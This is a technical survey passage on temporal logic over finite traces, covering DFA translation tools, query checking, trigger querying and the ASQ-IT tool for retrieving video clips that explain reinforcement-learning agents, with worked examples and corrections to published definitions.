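Short queries usually have no such comparison between frames. Only temporal operators place conditions on later frames, so describing the first or last frame in more detail adds no states. The query "starts in Lane 1 behind a car and ends in Lane 3 with no car ahead", written L1 ∧ B ∧ F G(L3 ∧ ¬B), still has a four-state DFA. De Giacomo and Favorito report that the DFA is manageable in most cases. They also rely on minimisation, which merges states that accept exactly the same continuations. The minimal DFA is often about the size of the NFA it came from.

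Long lists of requirements are more likely to produce a large DFA. For example, "all ten of these events happen, in any order" is a conjunction of ten formulas F p, and its DFA needs 1,024 states, one for each set of events that are still missing.

The alphabet also grows exponentially. Duret-Lutz and colleagues point out that n predicates always give 2^n letters, not just in the worst case. The table above has only three columns of next states because it groups letters by lane. Most of the translation tools do something similar with multi-terminal binary decision diagrams (MTBDDs), which test one predicate at a time and stop as soon as the next state is certain. In q1, testing L3 is enough, because the next state is q2 if L3 is true and q1 otherwise.

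### Translation tools

MONA, from 1995, is the oldest of the tools still in use. It converts formulas of first-order logic, or of the more expressive monadic second-order logic, into minimal DFAs and stores their transitions as MTBDDs. It can therefore process an LTLf formula once a program has translated it into first-order logic. *Symbolic LTLf Synthesis* (2017) compared this method with Spot, a library built mainly for infinite traces. With a limit of 120 seconds, MONA solved about twice as many cases as Spot for each number of variables. LTLf2DFA, a Python package by Francesco Fuggitti, also uses MONA. It writes the formula as a MONA program and returns the DFA.

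First-order logic makes the worst case worse, because each quantifier can force another subset construction and so another exponential increase in size. Later tools therefore split up the temporal formula. Lisa, from *Hybrid Compositional Reasoning for Reactive Synthesis from Finite-Horizon Specifications* (2019), splits the outermost conjunction, uses MONA to translate each part and then combines the DFAs. De Giacomo and Favorito's Lydia splits the formula at every operator, builds DFAs for the smallest parts first and minimises after each step. In theory, Lydia can still go through any number of exponential increases, as MONA can.

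De Giacomo and Favorito tested the tools on 24 formulas about the game Nim, with a limit of 300 seconds each. Lydia built 19 of the DFAs, Lisa built 16, and the plain MONA route built only the smallest one. On one of the larger formulas, Lydia took 35 seconds and Lisa took 109. But Lydia ran out of memory on the largest formulas describing binary counters, which Lisa could translate.

The 2025 translator by Duret-Lutz and colleagues goes back to progression. For each remaining formula it builds one MTBDD that contains the remainders for all letters, so it doesn't have to process the letters one by one. It also applies simple rewriting rules, including the one that reduced G L3 ∨ F G L3 to F G L3 above. Spot has included the translator since version 2.14 as the command ltlf2dfa, which is unrelated to the Python package despite the name. The published benchmark measures a larger task, deciding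 whether some controller can make a formula true whatever its inputs, and the group's program solved more cases than any of the seven other tools.

Winkler and colleagues report timings that are more relevant to a search. They took rules mined from business-process logs, joined the rules for each log into one long conjunction, and checked it against traces from the same log. They tested 3,637 pairs of formula and trace, with a limit of 180 seconds per pair. The times below are for the pairs that finished and include both building the DFA and reading one trace.

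| Method | Pairs finished | Median time | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFA from Lydia | 2,621 | 0.09 s | 0.80 s |
| DFA from Spot | 2,621 | 0.01 s | 2.11 s |
| Progression without a DFA | 3,535 | 0.19 s | 2.71 s |
| Spot and progression in parallel | 3,577 | 0.11 s | 4.42 s |

Both translators failed on more than a quarter of the pairs, almost always while building the DFA. Progression avoids most of these failures because it computes only the remainders that the trace leads to. But it has to repeat the rewriting for every new trace, while a DFA can be built once and used on a whole library of recordings. A typical query about a driving agent is also much shorter than these conjunctions, so Spot's median time of a hundredth of a second is probably a better guide to what translating one involves than the failures are.

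Translation rarely fails on the standard benchmarks for controller design either. *Optimal LTLf Synthesis* (2026), which uses Spot for this step, reports that 30 of 1,145 benchmarks reached the 300-second time limit during translation. *Fast Obligation Translation and Synthesis* (2026) has since extended the MTBDD technique to a class of formulas on infinite traces, where it also sped up Spot's translation.

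## How people inspected systems and agents before 2023

An automaton can search a recording only if the user supplies a complete formula, which requires knowing what to look for. Before ASQ-IT, researchers in two fields had worked on helping people who don't know exactly what to look for. In formal verification, which uses logic to prove that systems are correct, the user wrote part of a formula and a program computed the rest. In research on explaining agents, the user chose from a few kinds of question or watched clips that an algorithm had selected.

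### Formulas with a hole

The standard tool in verification, the model checker, takes a formula and a model of the system, which lists the system's states and the possible moves between them, and determines whether every possible run satisfies the formula. Chan (2000), in *Temporal-Logic Queries*, pointed out that people can also use model checkers to learn about a system, by guessing a property, checking it and revising the guess. Chan's method, query checking, lets them leave a hole in the formula, written "?", which the program fills with a condition on a single state. The completed formula has to be true of every run and should be as strong as possible.

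With G ?, for example, the user asks for the strongest condition that is always true. Amitai and colleagues give the example G(? → X fail), with which an engineer asks what guarantees that the system will fail at the next step. Here the strongest formula has the weakest condition, because a rule that covers more states is a stronger claim. (Chan calls the formula with the hole a "query", whereas a query in ASQ-IT has no hole.)

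The ten-frame log is a single run, not a model, but it is short enough that such holes can be filled by hand. Of the six sets of predicates possible on its road, only {L3, B} never occurs. The strongest answer to G ? is therefore ¬(L3 ∧ B), which means the agent is never behind a car in Lane 3. For G(? → X L3), the answer is B ∧ ¬L1, "behind a car but not in Lane 1". Only frame 4 fits this condition, and the agent is in Lane 3 in frame 5. The condition also covers {L3, B}, but only vacuously.

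Some holes have no single best answer. The log satisfies F L1 and F L3 but not F(L1 ∧ L3), so F ? has at least two answers that cannot be combined. Chan proved that recognising the formulas that always have a single best answer takes exponential time in the worst case, and so defined a restricted class of formulas that always have one. For this class, the time needed to find the answer grows linearly with the size of the model and the length of the formula.

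Chan tried the method on a published model of a cache protocol, which keeps several processors' copies of shared memory consistent. The model's code listed properties to check for processors 0 and 1 but none for processor 2, probably because the author assumed that all three behaved alike. Chan computed the answer to G ? for all three processors and found that processor 2 could never read or write. The cause was a typing error in the code. Checking the listed properties could not have exposed the error, since none of them mentioned processor 2.

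A second model described a shuttle's autopilot. One of its listed properties had the form "if the component is idle or finished, then …". Chan replaced the condition with a placeholder, and the query returned "true". This meant the conclusion held whatever the component was doing, so the model satisfied the original property vacuously.

Chan's formulas were in CTL, a logic for trees of possible futures. *Temporal Logic Query Checking* (Bruns and Godefroid, 2001) extended the method to a wide range of temporal logics.

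### Filling the hole from recordings

All of this requires a full model, which is rarely available when the system is a neural network driving in a simulator. In *Temporal-Logic Query Checking over Finite Data Streams*, Huang and Cleaveland (2020) replaced the model with a set of finite recordings, such as server logs. The user supplies a formula with a missing condition, and their program finds every condition that makes the completed formula true of all the recordings. Other methods learn whole formulas from recordings.

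The program builds an automaton for the negation of the formula, with the hole still in its transitions, and combines it with an automaton that accepts only the recording. Any path to an accepting state would mean that the recording violates the formula. Filling the hole with a condition disables some transitions, and the condition is a solution exactly when no path to an accepting state remains. If there are several strongest solutions, the program returns all of them.

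Huang and Cleaveland tested the program on synthetic sales figures for 100 products over three years. The predicate prod19 is true on days when product 19 sold more than on the day before. They used a formula that amounts to G(prod19 → F ?) to find out what follows such a rise. When they paired product 19 with product 96, the strongest answers were prod19 ∧ ¬prod96 and ¬prod19 ∧ ¬prod96. They took these answers to suggest that a rise for product 19 leads to an eventual decline for product 96.

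The answers are weaker evidence than that. On a finite trace in which p occurs, G(p → F q) is true exactly when q is true at or after the last step with p. The answers therefore depend only on the days from product 19's last rise to the end of the recording. Likewise, an answer to G(B → F ?) on the ten-frame log only has to be true in frame 8, 9 or 10. Huang and Cleaveland also divided the data into quarters and months, which is a better test because an answer must then fit the end of every period.

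The method also becomes slow as the number of products grows. On the full recording of 1,095 days, it took an average of 2.4 seconds with two products, 3.5 with three and 17 with four, but with five it reached the one-hour limit. The algorithm may have to consider every combination of the possible sets of predicates, so a fifth predicate can raise the number of combinations from 65,536 to about 4.3 billion. Recordings of a single month contain fewer different sets, so the method could handle seven products in about ten minutes on average.

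### Runs as answers

In *What Triggers a Behavior?*, Kupferman and Lustig (2007) objected that query checking finds only conditions on a single moment. A programmer who wants to know why a function receives a certain value usually cares less about the state at that moment than about what led up to it. Their alternative, trigger querying, takes a system and a formula φ and finds the finite sequences of predicate sets that trigger φ. A sequence triggers φ if, whenever a run of the system begins with that sequence, φ is true of the part of the run that starts at the sequence's last step.

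Suppose an agent moves from Lane 2 to Lane 3 always, and only, after two frames in a row behind a car in Lane 2. Being behind a car in Lane 2 does not guarantee that Lane 3 comes next, because it might be the first of the two frames. Query checking therefore finds no useful condition for G(? → X L3), but the triggers of X L3 include every possible sequence that ends in {L2, B}, {L2, B}.

A formula φ can have infinitely many triggers, but an automaton can always describe them. Kupferman and Lustig build this automaton with a subset construction. After each step of a sequence, it keeps the set of states that the system could have reached, and it accepts if φ is true of every run from each of those states. When the formula "an error never comes next" fails, a model checker returns a counterexample, a run showing that an error can follow, whereas a trigger guarantees that one will. A sequence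 that the system cannot produce leaves the set of states empty, so it counts vacuously as a trigger. Kupferman and Lustig define a variant that excludes these sequences.

The number of such sets can be exponential in the number of system states, so they also propose searching only for triggers up to a given length. *An abstraction-refinement framework for trigger querying* (Avni and Kupferman, 2011) replaces the system with a simplified version and returns two sets of sequences, one containing only triggers and another containing every trigger. Avni later co-designed ASQ-IT.

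Kupferman and Lustig expected trigger querying to be an "interactive dialog". A user might ask what triggers an error, look at the answer, and then restrict it to sequences without an acknowledgement. They also suggested using it outside verification, for instance to find out which scenarios trigger an action of a robot's arm. ASQ-IT users also ask, look and refine, but the tool needs only recordings. A clip shows that something happened once and does not guarantee that it always will.

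### Fixed forms of question

Meanwhile, robotics researchers built systems that answer questions about an agent in words. *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation* (Hayes and Shah, 2017) describes one for several kinds of robot controller, including some trained by deep reinforcement learning. The user fills in a fixed template, for instance to ask when the robot will take a certain action. According to Amitai and colleagues, the system then finds a Boolean expression that covers most of the states relevant to the question and converts it into text. This expression serves much the same purpose as the condition that fills the hole in one of Chan's queries, but it has to fit only most of the states, not all of them.

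A sentence is quicker to take in than a set of clips, and it gives a general pattern that a viewer of clips would have to work out. But a sentence about what happens in "most" cases leaves out the exceptions, which someone looking for a fault may need to see. Amitai and colleagues also object that the templates limit what people can ask, and that the system requires access to the agent's code and demonstrations that a programmer has annotated. Hayes and Shah illustrated their system with example cases, whereas ASQ-IT's designers ran user studies.

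Other tools let people explore recordings directly. DQNViz (2018) was a visual system for deep Q-networks, neural networks that estimate the value of each action. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes it as combining training statistics with displays of whole trajectories and shorter segments, for agents that play Atari games. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists it among the interfaces for experts debugging an agent. In a 2021 system by Cruz and Igarashi, the user could pause a long video at any step and ask about the agent's choice of action there. Amitai and colleagues note that the user would first have to scan the video for the right step, and suggest that a search like theirs could find it.

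### Clips chosen by importance

Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, took the choice of clips away from the user altogether. Their algorithm produces a policy summary by scoring the states that the agent passes through and showing short clips around those with the highest scores. The score uses the agent's Q-values, where Q(s, a) is the agent's estimate of the total future reward if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. The importance of a state is the gap between the best and the worst action:

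I(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a)

The invented values below show how this works for the five actions on the highway.

| Situation | Left | Right | Faster | Slower | Nothing | I(s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open road | 8.0 | 8.1 | 8.3 | 7.8 | 8.2 | 0.5 |
| Close behind a slow car, with another car on the right | 7.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 6.5 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| Crash no longer avoidable | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

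A summary with room for one clip would show the second situation, where a wrong choice does the most harm. The unavoidable crash scores lowest of the three because by then no action makes much difference. A clip of that crash would have to come from an earlier state, when the agent could still avoid it.

The score also depends on how accurate the agent's estimates are. Suppose the agent has not learned that the car on its right is dangerous, and its five values in the second situation are 7.0, 6.8, 6.6, 6.7 and 6.9. The gap is then only 0.4, less than on the open road, so the summary would leave out a situation that the agent misjudges, which matters most to someone looking for faults.

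A fixed summary is meant to give people an overview of an agent. Amir and Amir wanted to show people an agent's capabilities and limitations across different situations, whereas earlier methods had explained single decisions. They expected this to help people choose between agents or decide how much autonomy to give one. In their experiment, participants judged agents' capabilities more successfully with HIGHLIGHTS summaries than with baseline summaries, and rated them more helpful. A variant that selects more diverse states improved participants' judgements further. People only have to watch a summary, and it can show newcomers things they would not have thought to ask about.

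Amitai and colleagues, who later compared ASQ-IT with a summary of this kind in an experiment, object that the designer chooses the selection rule and the user has no control over it. They argue that static explanations answer the researchers' questions and not the users'. However, in *Agent Strategy Summarization*, Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne (2018) had already envisioned summarisation as a collaborative process between agents and people.

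Viewers' lack of control over the summary matters when they want to check a suspicion. Amitai and colleagues noticed that their Frogger agent sometimes moved down, away from its goal, for no apparent reason. A viewer who sees this in a summary may wonder whether it also happens when the road ahead is free, but the summary includes other such cases only if they happen to score highly.

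## The query language of ASQ-IT, 2023 to 2024

A viewer who wonders whether the frog also retreats when the road ahead is free can use ASQ-IT to request clips of that behaviour. The query is F(action-down ∧ clear-above), where the first predicate describes the agent's action and the second describes a free space above the frog. Amitai and colleagues released a preprint about the system in January 2023, and the journal *Artificial Intelligence* published a longer version in October 2024. The two papers are the first full account of using LTLf to retrieve clips that explain an agent.

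ASQ-IT's users choose from drop-down menus, and the program assembles their choices into a temporal-logic formula, which they never see. They can therefore ask only the questions whose formulas the menus can produce.

### From free text to menus

Amitai and colleagues chose menus after trying two freer designs in pilot studies. They first let participants type requests in ordinary language, prompting them to describe behaviour that would be problematic, positive or interesting to see. The answers showed what people cared about, but they ranged from very general to very specific, and many were too ambiguous for a formal system.

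One participant wrote "The Frog takes time before jumping on a log", which doesn't specify how many frames count as taking time. Another wanted to see the frog get across the obstacle "the fastest". No formula can express this for a single clip, because whether a clip is the fastest depends on all the others. A third request was that the frog "can hop away from vehicles". This describes an ability, but a clip can only show an instance of it.

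Next, the researchers taught participants a small template language, which they typed into text boxes. A request needed a start state and an end state, and could also include intermediate states or constraints on what happened between them. For "the frog crosses the river without turning back", a participant would enter roughly this:

- start-state: frog before river
- disallowed-actions: down
- end-state: frog above river

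Requests became better defined, but people could still mistype them. The final design prevented this by replacing the text boxes with menus, which also limit the number of possible queries and give users less to keep in mind. Further pilot studies refined the menus.

The pilot studies also influenced the choice of predicates. Participants often asked about the highway agent's lane and its position relative to other cars, so the interface has one menu for lane and another for relative position. Putting all the lanes in a single menu also stops users from asking for a car that is in two lanes at once.

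### Patterns made for verification

Engineers who verify systems have similar trouble writing formulas. *Patterns in Property Specifications for Finite-State Verification* (Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett, 1999) gives the example of a rule that a lift may arrive at a floor at most twice between being called there and opening its doors. The rule takes one English sentence, but its LTL formula has five nested "until" operators.

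They addressed this with specification patterns, which are ready-made formulas with gaps for the user's own conditions. The "absence" pattern, for example, means that something never happens, and the "response" pattern means that one thing always follows another. Each pattern also has a scope, the part of the run where it applies, such as between an event Q and an event R.

Dwyer and colleagues collected 555 specifications from at least 35 sources, and 511 (92%) fitted one of their patterns. Response was the most common pattern, with 245 cases. The survey suggests that a short list of patterns can cover most of what engineers want to state, but it did not test whether patterns help people write correct formulas.

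The survey also gives weak evidence that patterns influence what people choose to state. Among specifications by the researchers and their associates, the share with a limited scope rose from 5% before they had the pattern system to 33% afterwards. The samples were small (165 and 139 specifications), and the writers knew the system well. A menu could similarly influence someone exploring an agent, by suggesting some questions and making others less likely to come to mind.

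ASQ-IT adopts the idea of a formula with gaps but uses a new pattern. Amitai and colleagues designed this pattern for queries because, to their knowledge, all earlier LTLf patterns were meant for verification.

### Why "if" is the wrong word for a search

The difference between verification and search matters for the template from the pilot studies, which Amitai and colleagues translate into LTLf as follows:

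start-state → (¬disallowed-actions) U end-state

This formula requires the agent to avoid the disallowed actions until it reaches the end state, but only if the clip begins in the start state. A clip that begins anywhere else satisfies the formula vacuously, so someone searching for river crossings could receive any clip in which the frog starts on the road.

In the ten-frame log, this adds sixteen unwanted clips to the results of one query. The query has Lane 1 as its start state, Lane 3 as its end state, and having no car ahead as its disallowed condition. Its formula is L1 → (B U L3), which 28 of the log's 45 clips satisfy. The sixteen unwanted clips do not begin in Lane 1, including the clip of frames 5–6, in which the agent moves from Lane 3 to Lane 2. Replacing "if" with "and" gives L1 ∧ (B U L3), which only the other twelve clips satisfy.

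In verification, "if" is the right choice. A verifier checks that every run obeys a rule, and a run in which the condition never arises has not broken it. With "and" in the formula, a lift that nobody called would count as faulty. The scopes of Dwyer and colleagues work the same way: if the events that mark out a scope never occur, the specification is true. In Specification Patterns' *Property Pattern Mappings for LTL*, an online table of formulas for the patterns, "P is absent between Q and R" is written

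G((Q ∧ ¬R ∧ F R) → (¬P U R))

Every run without Q satisfies this, as it should. But a user searching for clips wants examples of something happening between Q and R, and a clip without Q is not one. The same difference exists in ordinary logic between "all swans are white", which means that if something is a swan, it is white, and "some swans are white", which means that something is a swan *and* is white.

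Verification patterns can still be useful in a search if the user negates them to look for violations. The negation of L1 → (B U L3) is L1 ∧ ¬(B U L3), which does require the clip to begin in Lane 1.

### The three constraints

In the final interface, users specify a start condition, an end condition and a constraint on what happens between them. Each condition is a combination of predicates without temporal operators. For example, choosing "Lane 1" and "behind" for the first frame gives the start condition L1 ∧ B. Users can leave a menu blank, which places no condition on the clip.

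The language has three kinds of constraint. In the table, *start* and *end* are the two conditions, and *c* and *d* are the conditions the constraint is about.

| Constraint | Preprint, 2023 | Journal, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| c changes | start ∧ c ∧ X F(¬c ∧ F end) | start ∧ c ∧ F ¬c ∧ F G end |
| c stays constant | start ∧ c ∧ X(c U end) | start ∧ c ∧ X(c U end) |
| c changes into d | start ∧ c ∧ ¬d ∧ X F(¬c ∧ d ∧ F end) | start ∧ c ∧ ¬d ∧ F(¬c ∧ d) ∧ F G end |

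All three join the start condition to the rest with "and", so a clip that begins in the wrong state can't match.

Suppose a user asks for clips that start in Lane 1 behind a car and end in Lane 3, with the constraint that "behind a car" changes. Under the 2023 formula, the agent must at some point have no car ahead, and must be in Lane 3 then or later. The formula places no condition on the rest of the clip. Thirteen clips match: the twelve that start in frame 2 or 3 and end in frame 5 or later, and clip 8–10. Clip 2–7 matches even though it ends with the agent back in Lane 1.

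The journal version adds F G L3, so the last frame has to be in Lane 3. Only five clips match: 2–5, 3–5, 2–10, 3–10 and 8–10. In general, a clip matches the journal version exactly when it matches the 2023 version and its last frame satisfies the end condition. The journal version also drops the X, which makes no difference because the constraint has to be true in the first frame and so cannot become false before the second.

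The two versions differ less in practice than in these counts, because ASQ-IT's search stops at the earliest frame where a match ends. If a match under the 2023 version continues after the agent has reached Lane 3, it contains a shorter match that ends there, and the search finds that one first. The difference would matter in a program that listed every match.

"Changes" only requires *c* to be false in at least one frame, and *c* can become true again afterwards. For example, if the user asks for a clip that ends in Lane 1 instead of Lane 3, clip 2–8 matches even though the agent is behind a car in both the first and last frames.

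"Changes into" requires a later frame where *c* is false and *d* is true. With the original start and end conditions, "Lane 1 changes into Lane 2" matches the same thirteen clips in the 2023 version and the same five in the journal version. The change can be indirect, so "Lane 1 changes into Lane 3" also matches clip 3–5, where the agent passes through Lane 2.

"Stays constant" has the same formula in both versions, so the journal's correction for the last frame does not apply to it. For "behind a car stays constant", with the same start and end conditions, the formula is

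L1 ∧ B ∧ X(B U L3)

Under the standard definition of "until", this matches the same twelve clips as L1 ∧ (B U L3), including those that continue after the agent has left Lane 3. It does not match clip 8–10.

This formula also depends heavily on the end condition. If a blank menu means "true", a user who specifies no end gets L1 ∧ B ∧ X(B U true). The right-hand side of the until is true immediately, so the agent doesn't have to stay behind a car after the first frame. Seventeen clips match, including 8–10. A user who wants the agent to stay behind a car throughout, wherever it ends up, needs L1 ∧ B ∧ G B.

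### An "until" with an extra frame

Both papers by Amitai and colleagues cite De Giacomo and Vardi for the logic, but the definition of "until" they print differs from the usual one in De Giacomo and Vardi's paper. The only change is ≤ instead of <, which means that φ U ψ, as printed, also requires φ to be true in the frame where ψ comes true.

It decides whether clip 3–5 matches the query "starts in Lane 1 behind a car, stays behind a car, ends in Lane 3":

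| Frame | True predicates | Standard "until" requires | Printed "until" requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | {L1, B} | L1 and B | L1 and B |
| 4 | {L2, B} | B | B |
| 5 | {L3} | L3 | L3 and B |

The clip matches under the standard definition but not under the printed one, because the agent has no car ahead in frame 5. No clip in the log matches under the printed definition, since the agent is never behind a car in Lane 3.

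An example from Amitai and colleagues gives some support to the printed definition. They describe a drive from Lane 1 to Lane 4 under this constraint as one in which the agent is behind some car "throughout the whole clip". If the clip ends as soon as the agent reaches Lane 4, the printed definition requires a car ahead in every frame, while the standard one allows the last frame to have none.

However, the printed definition makes other reasonable queries impossible to match. For example, a user who wants to see the agent change lanes might ask for clips in which it starts in Lane 1, stays there and ends in Lane 2. Under the standard definition, clip 3–4 matches L1 ∧ X(L1 U L2). Under the printed definition, the agent would have to be in both lanes in the same frame, so no recording could contain a match.

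The formula from the pilot template, L1 → (B U L3), gives even worse results. Under the printed definition, it excludes all twelve clips that begin in Lane 1 and returns the sixteen that match vacuously.

"Eventually" and "always" are the same under either definition, because their left-hand side is "true". Of the three constraints, only "stays constant" depends on which definition is used.

The definition that ASQ-IT actually follows depends on its software more than on the text of the papers. It builds its automata with Fuggitti's *LTLf2DFA* (2019), which presumably uses the standard "until". If so, someone who asks to see the agent stay behind a car can receive clip 3–5 and find no car ahead in its last frame. (The journal version also has a slip in its example for "always": it swaps the sequence that stays in Lane 1 with the one that leaves it.)

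### How many questions the menus allow

For the highway, Amitai and colleagues count 5 start positions, 5 start lanes, 6 end positions, 5 end lanes and 40 combinations of constraints, which multiply to 30,000 possible queries. The Frogger interface allows 10,935,000,000 queries.

These figures count combinations of menu choices, and not all combinations are useful. For example, a start in Lane 2 with the constraint "Lane 1 stays constant" would require the agent to be in both lanes in the first frame. The figures for the two games differ mostly because of how much detail a query can give about a single frame. Frogger has predicates for the frog's location, for what is above, below and beside it, and for its action, and each additional menu multiplies the number of combinations. Even with eleven billion possible queries, a user can only specify a start, an end and a constraint.

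The interface also supports fewer queries than the logic behind it. The 2023 preprint by Amitai and colleagues gives "not in Lane 1, and behind some car" as a possible start condition, but participants in a later study asked for a "not in" option and a way to set several constraints at once.

### What users wanted to ask

When Amitai and colleagues asked people what was missing from the highway interface, most mentioned the agent's speed and its distance from other cars. They also wanted to specify where the other cars were and how long the video should be. When asked which situations interested them, they named obstacles on the road, merging lanes, emergency vehicles and cars that suddenly brake or accelerate.

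The researchers describe such requests as complex or impossible to represent in LTLf, which seems too pessimistic for several of them. The saved states contain speeds and positions, so an expert could add predicates such as "faster than 25 metres per second" or "less than ten metres behind another car" without changing the logic. LTLf can already express a minimum length, since X X true means that the clip has at least three frames. However, if the simulator has no emergency vehicles, no query language can find them in its recordings.

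LTLf is less suited to comparing quantities over time. For example, "the gap to the car in front halves" compares distances in two different frames, but a predicate is only true or false for a single frame. The expert could approximate the comparison with several distance bands, but this would require more predicates and longer menus, and participants said they would prefer fewer options.

Amitai and colleagues also want users to be able to ask for "risky" behaviour. Someone would first have to define "risky" in terms a program can search for, and a short distance at high speed is one possible definition. The researchers also suggest that a large language model could turn free text, which they abandoned in the pilots, into queries. They warn that this might reduce performance because it would not limit users' queries as the menus do.

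Earlier versions of the interface could express one kind of request that the final version cannot. They let users specify intermediate states, for example to find a "zig-zag" in which the agent starts in Lane 1, visits Lane 4 and ends in Lane 1 again. Participants in the later study asked for this option. Restoring it would take little work, because the search accepts any LTLf formula and the interface only has to produce one. Amitai and colleagues write the zig-zag as

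lane-1 ∧ F(lane-4 ∧ F lane-1)

For the log's three-lane road, the corresponding formula is L1 ∧ F(L3 ∧ F L1). It matches twelve clips, which start in one of the first three frames and end in frame 7 or later. Six end in frame 9 or 10, after the agent has left Lane 1 again, because the formula requires the agent to return to Lane 1 but not to end there. L1 ∧ F(L3 ∧ F G L1) also requires the agent to be in Lane 1 in the clip's last frame, so it matches only the six clips that end in frame 7 or 8.

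## Finding the matching clips in a recording

Once the menus have produced a formula, the program has to find clips that satisfy it. Testing every clip in a 400-frame episode separately would take about 10.7 million frame readings. Running the query's DFA once from each possible first frame takes up to 80,200, because one run tests all the clips that begin at that frame. ASQ-IT reads each frame at most twice, so it needs no more than 800 readings, but it returns only some of the matches.

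### One pass forward, one pass back

The forward pass runs the automaton for F φ, where φ is the query, and stops at the first frame where the automaton accepts. This frame, ℓ, is the last frame of a match.

The backward pass starts at ℓ and finds the first frame of the match, k. It uses the automaton for φ itself in reverse: the accepting states become start states, the start state becomes the accepting state, and every transition changes direction. Several states may lead to the same state on the same letter, so the reversed automaton is usually nondeterministic and the program has to keep a set of states, Q′. In their 2023 preprint, Amitai and colleagues give the rule for updating it. At first Q′ contains the accepting states of the query's DFA. After reading a frame whose set of true predicates is σ, the program computes

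new Q′ = {q : δ(q, σ) is in the old Q′}

and it stops as soon as Q′ contains the start state q0.

For the query "from Lane 1 to Lane 3" on the ten-frame log, the forward automaton first accepts at frame 5, so ℓ = 5. The backward pass then uses the four-state DFA, in which q1 is the waiting state and q2 is the accepting state.

| Frame read | True predicates | Q′ afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| none yet | | {q2} |
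| 5 | {L3} | {q1, q2} |
| 4 | {L2, B} | {q1, q2} |
| 3 | {L1, B} | {q0, q1, q2} |

Frame 5 adds q1 because a frame in Lane 3 leads to q2 from both q1 and q2. Frame 4 changes nothing. Frame 3 adds q0 because a frame in Lane 1 leads from q0 to q1. Therefore k = 3, and the search returns frames 3 to 5.

The search then restarts at frame 6 with both automata reset. The forward pass accepts at frame 10, the last frame of the recording. The backward pass goes through the same four sets and stops at frame 8, so the search returns frames 8 to 10.

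### Why this is correct, and linear

The forward pass is correct by the definition of F φ. It stops at the first acceptance, so ℓ is the earliest end frame of any match that begins at or after the restart.

After the backward pass has read frames ℓ down to i, Q′ contains exactly the states from which the DFA, reading frames i to ℓ forwards, ends in an accepting state. The proof is by induction. The statement is true before any frame has been read, because Q′ starts as the set of accepting states. Suppose it is true for frames i + 1 to ℓ. The update puts a state q into the new Q′ exactly when frame i takes q to a state in the old Q′, from which frames i + 1 to ℓ lead to acceptance. So the statement is also true for frames i to ℓ. Therefore q0 is in Q′ after frame i exactly when the clip from i to ℓ satisfies the query. The forward pass has already established that a match ends at ℓ, so the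 backward pass must reach a frame after which q0 is in Q′. The first such frame is the latest possible start of the match, because the pass reads backwards from ℓ.

Neither pass goes back beyond the last restart, so over the whole recording the forward passes read each frame once and the backward passes read it at most once, however many matches there are. The running time is therefore linear in n for a fixed query. Each backward step may check every state of the DFA, which is why Amitai and colleagues add that the length of the recording should be much greater than the size of the automata.

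The listing printed in the journal version has two index errors. It moves the index i to the next frame before checking whether the automaton has accepted, then sets ℓ = i. On the log this gives ℓ = 6, so the backward pass starts by reading frame 6, which is in Lane 2. No state leads to q2 on that frame, so Q′ becomes empty and the pass never finds a start. With "behind a car stays constant", whose automaton never leaves its accepting state, the listing returns the clip 2–6 instead of 3–5. The corrections are to set ℓ = i − 1 after the first loop, start the second loop at ℓ, and set k = i + 1 after it. The first loop also needs to stop at the end of the recording if it finds no match. The preprint describes the passes in prose with the right indices, and the software presumably has them right too, since the listing as printed would fail on one of the simplest queries.

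The preprint describes joining all the episodes in a library into one long trace. If one episode ended in Lane 1 and the next began in Lane 3, a search for "from Lane 1 to Lane 3" would return the join between them, showing a jump across the road that never happened. In the experiments for the journal version, Amitai and colleagues searched each episode separately, which prevents such false matches.

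### What the search leaves out

Eight clips in the log match "from Lane 1 to Lane 3", and the search returns two of them. It drops 1–5, 2–5 and 7–10 because, for each, another match starts later and ends on the same frame. It drops 1–10, 2–10 and 3–10 because they overlap with 3–5, which it has already returned. Twelve clips match "starts in Lane 1 behind a car, stays behind a car, ends in Lane 3" under the standard definition of "until", and the search returns only 3–5. The other eleven contain that clip plus extra frames before it, after it, or both.

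This is a sensible selection for a query about an event, because the user gets one clip of each of the agent's two crossings to Lane 3. Returning every match could be very repetitive. If an agent spent 200 frames in Lane 1, one in Lane 2 and 200 in Lane 3, its single crossing would produce 40,000 matches, all containing the same three frames. ASQ-IT would return only those three frames. Ending each clip as early as possible also leaves the most frames for later clips, so no other selection of non-overlapping matches contains more clips.

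However, the selection removes the lead-up to the behaviour. A clip for "from Lane 1 to Lane 3" always begins at the agent's last frame in Lane 1. In clip 3–5, the viewer sees the agent behind a car for one frame before it changes lanes, and can't tell that it was already behind one in frame 2. Someone who wants to know why the agent changed lanes probably cares most about the seconds before it did. The problem is worse for a query about a single moment, such as the frog moving down when the space above it is free, F(action-down ∧ clear-above). The shortest match is one frame long, so without a further rule the clip would be a still image.

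It also works badly for queries about a condition that lasts. Suppose a user asks for clips in which the agent is never behind a car, G ¬B. Frames 5, 6 and 7 together satisfy this query, but so does frame 5 alone, so the search returns frame 5, restarts, and returns frames 6 and 7 as two more clips.

Finally, the restart can make the search miss a match that overlaps an earlier one. Suppose an agent weaves across the road for nine frames, in Lanes 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 2, 3, 2, 1. It makes two zig-zags, in frames 1–5 and 5–9, and the query L1 ∧ F(L3 ∧ F L1) matches both. After returning frames 1–5, the search restarts at frame 6 and misses the second zig-zag, which began at frame 5. A user who counted the clips would count one zig-zag instead of two. However, a missed match always overlaps a returned clip, because every match contains the last frame of at least one clip that the search returns.

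### Limits on length

Amitai and colleagues set a minimum and a maximum clip length to exclude long clips that begin and end as the user asked but contain so much other behaviour that they don't show what the user was looking for. For example, if an agent leaves Lane 1, drives in Lane 2 for half a minute and then moves to Lane 3, even the shortest matching clip is long and mostly shows the agent driving straight on.

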